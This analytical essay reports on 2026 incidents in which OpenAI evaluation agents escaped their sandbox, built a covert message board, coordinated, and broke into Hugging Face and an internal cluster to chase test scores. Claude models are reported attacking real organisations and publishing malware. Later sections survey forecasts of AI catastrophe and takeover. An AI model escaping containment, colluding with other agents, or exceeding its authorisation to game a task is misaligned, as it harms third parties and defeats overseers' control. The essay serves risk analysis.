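OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving them software to attack in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no internet access. One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when agents got stuck.

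The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note on a shared service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work alone, but they turned the service into a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Staff removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had a new board and had reached the internet again.

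Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

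Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July. Its staff connected the alarm to the attack the next day and disclosed their models' role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had just reported a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

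Drexler had proposed preventing collusion partly by limiting communication between AI systems. OpenAI had given many of these agents no way to communicate, but they made their own and used it to divide up the work and share what they found. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the hacking unethical, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. The agents restrained one another a little, but not enough to prevent the break-in. One agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems did so after another posted "GO" on the message board.

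### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

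Claude's task was to break into an imaginary company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. Claude came across real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

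- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
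- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but admits that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. It also warns against concluding too much from the newest model's better behaviour, because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

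### Changes in response to the incidents

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised to monitor future tests more closely and check outside firms more strictly, and began arranging for METR to review the incidents.

OpenAI made larger changes. It locked away the model mainly responsible, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and extended its monitoring to them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

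These safeguards are expensive. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a company under pressure from rivals has a reason to cut back once memory of the incident fades.

The European Commission moved more slowly. It was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before it gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, according to a Reuters report published by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October it sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip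 to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

Even then, the AI Act might not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but the lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) dispute whether the Act applies that broadly.

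Four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the report of planned investigations. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old pace. At that rate, a developer would have made about eight and a half months of old-pace progress in that time.

### Responses to what a model might do

The strongest government action of 2026 came on 12 June, before any of the summer's disclosures, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled access to both of its newest models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, that users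 could get around a model's safeguards. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal tests and no agreed threshold for danger.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this a "fragile truce". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the government's approach as volatile.

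A longer-lasting system followed in August, when the government reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. It was still secret in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that it was unclear which models it covered.

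Limiting who can use a model does little to control what it does inside its developer's own tests. Mythos 5, which the June order covered, published malicious software during one of Anthropic's tests. The US government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, as DW reported, but a version of the model took part in the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI also responded to a capability it feared. On 7 August it decided that its unreleased model Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's safety policy rates that capability "Critical" and committed the company to pausing development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models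 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but weakened that promise in February.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In writing, it gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The pause therefore can't be attributed entirely to the incident, since OpenAI's policy might have required one anyway.

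| Date in 2026 | Response | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US order restricts two Anthropic models | Feared capability | Lifted on 30 June |
| 23 July | Anthropic stops its hacking tests | Possible incidents found in its records | It promises better monitoring and outside review |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Feared capability | By 1 September it plans to release Astra soon |
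| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause, with its largest run still on hold | Both | The largest run restarts on 28 August |
| October | European Commission demands information | Incidents | Formal investigations planned for December or January |

### Whether the warnings worked

The first prediction has held so far. People misused AI for espionage before AI agents carried out a large intrusion by themselves, and the damage was limited and mostly repairable in every case. The incidents also grew more serious as models improved. Claude used basic techniques in Anthropic's tests, while the OpenAI agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

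The second prediction has a more mixed record. The best evidence for it is that, within days, OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to discover three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, which is how warning shots are supposed to work. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and gave METR and Redwood Research enough access to investigate independently.

But an earlier warning inside OpenAI had failed to stop the agents. Staff saw agents breaking the rules in late May, and in July they repaired the service that the agents had crashed without addressing why the agents had behaved that way. The agents were back within days. This closely resembles the pattern of superficial repairs that Bensinger expects.

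It is too early to know whether the later repairs fix the underlying problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test that tempts models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. A GPT-5.6 model without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around behaviour it had already seen, and a model that had learned to recognise such traps would also get a perfect score.

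The incidents did not stop development. The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions "but neither is stopping". Three weeks after disclosing its own incidents, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A short pause may be the right response to a fault that engineers can fix in two weeks, but two weeks is unlikely to be enough if the underlying problem is that models will do almost anything to score well.

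### How little five incidents can show

The espionage campaign, the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases make five incidents. If incidents are independent and their sizes all come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one will be the largest so far is one in six, whatever that distribution is.

How much larger a future incident might be depends on the tail of the size distribution. If incidents ten times as large are a quarter as common, as in the war example with an α of 1.6, the next incident has a 4% chance of being more than ten times the size of the largest of the first five. The chance of at least one that large in the next 20 incidents is 48%. Five incidents are far too few to estimate the tail, and the calculation assumes that AI systems stop becoming more capable.

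The record is also weak evidence for choosing between the continuum view and the all-or-nothing view, because both allow for small accidents. Suppose one person thinks that no AI incident could be terminal, and another thinks each has a 5% chance of being terminal. The first is certain that five incidents will all be survivable, and the second gives this a 77% chance. Five survivable incidents should therefore shift the odds toward the first person's view by a factor of only 1.3.

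No one knows how many incidents are missing from the record. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it looked for them, and a developer that keeps poor records or never checks them would have nothing to report. Spies and criminals also rarely disclose their successes. A very destructive incident would be hard to hide, so the missing cases are probably mostly small, but they could include those where an AI system was best at avoiding detection.

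The known cases also include no attempt to take lasting control. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to pass a test, although some began collecting passwords and access for the group instead of working on their own tasks. These cases were accidents and misuse, so they provide little evidence about how a deliberate takeover attempt would go.

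Finally, the most dangerous systems are very new. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, and the company confirmed that rating only on 1 September 2026. If systems like Astra caused a catastrophe once every ten years on average, there would still be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in the first three months.

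## What experts and forecasters expect

AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to show how bad the worst ones could be, so estimates of their size are mostly guesses. Many surveys cover only the chance of "doom" and leave out smaller disasters. A few cover causes, or disasters of more than one size, and these are more useful for choosing between the continuum view and the all-or-nothing view.

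### Which catastrophe people had in mind

In 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett published a survey of leading researchers in AI safety and governance. Respondents imagined that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each possible cause was.

| Cause | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A single AI system that suddenly becomes superintelligent | 16% |
| "Going out with a bang" (*What failure looks like*) | 16% |
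| "Going out with a whimper" (*What failure looks like*) | 18% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other causes | 25% |

The respondents gave Christiano's two gradual scenarios about twice as much probability as the sudden superintelligence scenario, although some of the "other causes" were variations on the scenarios in the first three rows. Most of these researchers evidently did not think an existential catastrophe required a sudden jump in capability. But because they had to assume such a catastrophe, their answers don't indicate how often AI would cause smaller disasters.

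### How many catastrophes would end in extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results of a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and the chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

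Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone. On the all-or-nothing view, this ratio should be close to 100%, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would almost always go on to kill everyone. A low ratio fits the continuum view better. The table uses the median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
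|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

By these figures, an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one, and 14 times as likely as an engineered pandemic, so AI is closer to all-or-nothing than those threats. But both groups' forecasts imply that at least three quarters of AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

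Extinction would kill ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so the probability of extinction divided by the probability of such a catastrophe is also the chance that the catastrophe grows tenfold. For wars, a power law with an α of 1.6 gives a 25% chance of growing tenfold, the same as the AI experts' ratio.

A low ratio is weaker evidence for the continuum view than it seems. Some forecasters in the tournament doubted that AI would kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and AI systems would gain little by hunting them down. If AI killed 99.99% of humanity, about 800,000 people would survive, and this would count in the tournament as a catastrophe but not as extinction. A forecaster who thought this was the only likely kind of AI catastrophe would have a ratio near zero, even though their view would be very close to the all-or-nothing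 view. Asking about a third size of disaster, such as the death of half of humanity, would help distinguish the two views.

A ratio of medians can also differ greatly from what most forecasters think. Suppose three people give these answers.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Second | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Third | 12% | 12% | 100% |

The median forecasts are 10% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, so the ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 10%. Yet two of the three people are certain that any catastrophe would kill everyone.

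The superforecasters' ratio also depends on the date. For 2030 they gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction, a ratio of 1% instead of 18%. They apparently expected early AI catastrophes to be much less likely to cause extinction than later ones, as the continuum view predicts. But people are bad at estimating chances as small as one in a million, so the lower ratio may only reflect guesswork.

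Around the time of the tournament, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 4%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the AI experts'.

### Forecasts of smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers that experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

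The experts' answer about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity depended on how far AI had advanced by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
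| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts imply that very large AI disasters would be surprisingly common compared with small ones. If disasters occur randomly at a steady rate, a 62% chance of at least one by 2050 corresponds to an average of 0.97 events, and a 5% chance corresponds to 0.05. Disasters with 800 million deaths would then be only about 19 times rarer than those with 50 deaths, although they are 16 million times as large.

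If that decline were even across all sizes, each tenfold rise in deaths would cut the frequency by a factor of 1.5 with rapid progress, or 1.9 with slow progress. For wars with an α of 1.6, the factor is about four. At that rate, a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths would imply a 0.004% chance of one with 800 million deaths.

The experts therefore expect AI disasters to have a much heavier tail than wars have had. The curve may be even flatter than this calculation suggests, because an event that cost $100 billion would count even if it killed nobody. The all-or-nothing view predicts a flat curve, but two points are too few to show whether the decline is steady or has a gap somewhere in the middle. The 2022 tournament suggests that the curve gets steeper at the top, since the AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe.

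Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% threshold because they expected governments to require protections in response to earlier warnings. That response is the fourth step of the argument for smaller disasters.

Other experts are far more pessimistic about the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030.

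If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The 18 risks surely overlap, since a cyberattack could also be a misuse of dangerous capabilities. But people may also give higher totals when a question divides one danger into many parts.

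### Losing control and losing lives

The most widely cited survey of AI researchers combines extinction and loss of control in one question. The 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A few very high estimates pull the mean up, but the figures don't show whether those respondents expected people to die or to lose power.

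The same problem affects the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Its 59 respondents gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it.

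Christiano avoided this problem in 2023 by estimating each outcome separately. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover at some point | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

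The 46% combines 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia. He estimates that half of takeovers would kill most people. Most people would survive the transition in more than half of the cases that make up the 46% (26 percentage points). His estimates therefore give permanent loss a high probability while allowing for very different death tolls.

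Collecting estimates into a single list hides these differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% in a list presented as estimates of extinction risk, though it also warns that people define "doom" differently. His estimate of the chance that most humans would die was less than half that. He also advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

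By November 2026 he was much more worried. In the Toronto lecture, he warned of a high risk of takeover within three years, calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells reports. For the next year alone, he thought the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Even allowing for his rough numbers, these estimates are a large increase from his 2023 estimate of 22%, which covered takeovers at any time, including by later systems that AI had built.

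Greenblatt, whose reasons for thinking AI systems might spare people came up earlier, has estimated how deadly a takeover would be. In the discussion of the February survey, a commenter quotes his guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. If extinction killed everyone now alive, the other takeovers would have to kill about a third of humanity on average, because

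0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%.

That average could come from many takeovers of intermediate deadliness, or from some that kill almost nobody and others that kill almost everyone. Shlegeris mostly agreed with Greenblatt's guess and put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%.

People who disagree sharply about extinction this century may agree more about severe harm in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, in a follow-up to the tournament. The groups' median forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart. For the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The second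 question covered more kinds of harm and a longer period, so it is unclear which of these differences brought the groups closer together.

### Speed, rivals and severity together

No survey described here collected the same people's views on takeoff speed, the number of leading developers and the severity of any disaster, so none tests the continuum view directly. LEAP comes closest, but its slow and rapid scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030, not in whether progress was smooth. It also leaves out the number of competitors.

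In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI and how good or bad the result would be for humanity, but they did not ask about competing AI systems. The median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Separate medians cannot show whether the people who expected a fast takeoff also expected a bad result.

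In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities were divided over whether AI would start improving itself at an accelerating rate.

One team of analysts combined all three questions in 2023, but used its own guesses instead of a survey. Assuming intense competition, the team gave a 70% chance that several systems would share power after a slow takeoff, compared with 40% after a fast one. Across all its scenarios, it estimated that 45% of AI catastrophes would be irreversible, including 63% of those in which people lost control of AI and 35% of the rest.

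A better survey could ask each respondent how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, first if takeoff were gradual and several developers were closely matched, then if one developer made a sudden leap. Respondents who accept the continuum view's reasoning about what limits harm should give a much lower answer to the first question. Those who expect systems to fail together might give similar answers to both.

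### Who answers, and how the question is put

The surveys that best distinguish between outcomes tend to have few or unusual respondents. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. One critic of the February 2026 survey thought the people invited to the event represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The audience at a public Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, three times the AI researchers' mean.

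The wording of a question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave different examples, the median was one in 15 million. An institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected. But if new wording cut the AI experts' extinction forecast to a tenth and didn't change their catastrophe forecast, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2.5%.

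The institute also had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, because of an error involving a question that required predicting other people's judgements.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such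 as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these in September 2026.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

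Underestimating AI progress probably made the tournament's forecasts of AI risk too low. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction more than quadrupled, to about 1%, when they assumed that AI able to transform the economy would arrive by 2070. Faster progress might not change the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk, though, because it could raise both by the same factor. The ratio depends on how well people could contain a disaster that had already killed hundreds of millions, and accurately forecasting AI's scores on mathematics tests is little evidence that someone can predict this.
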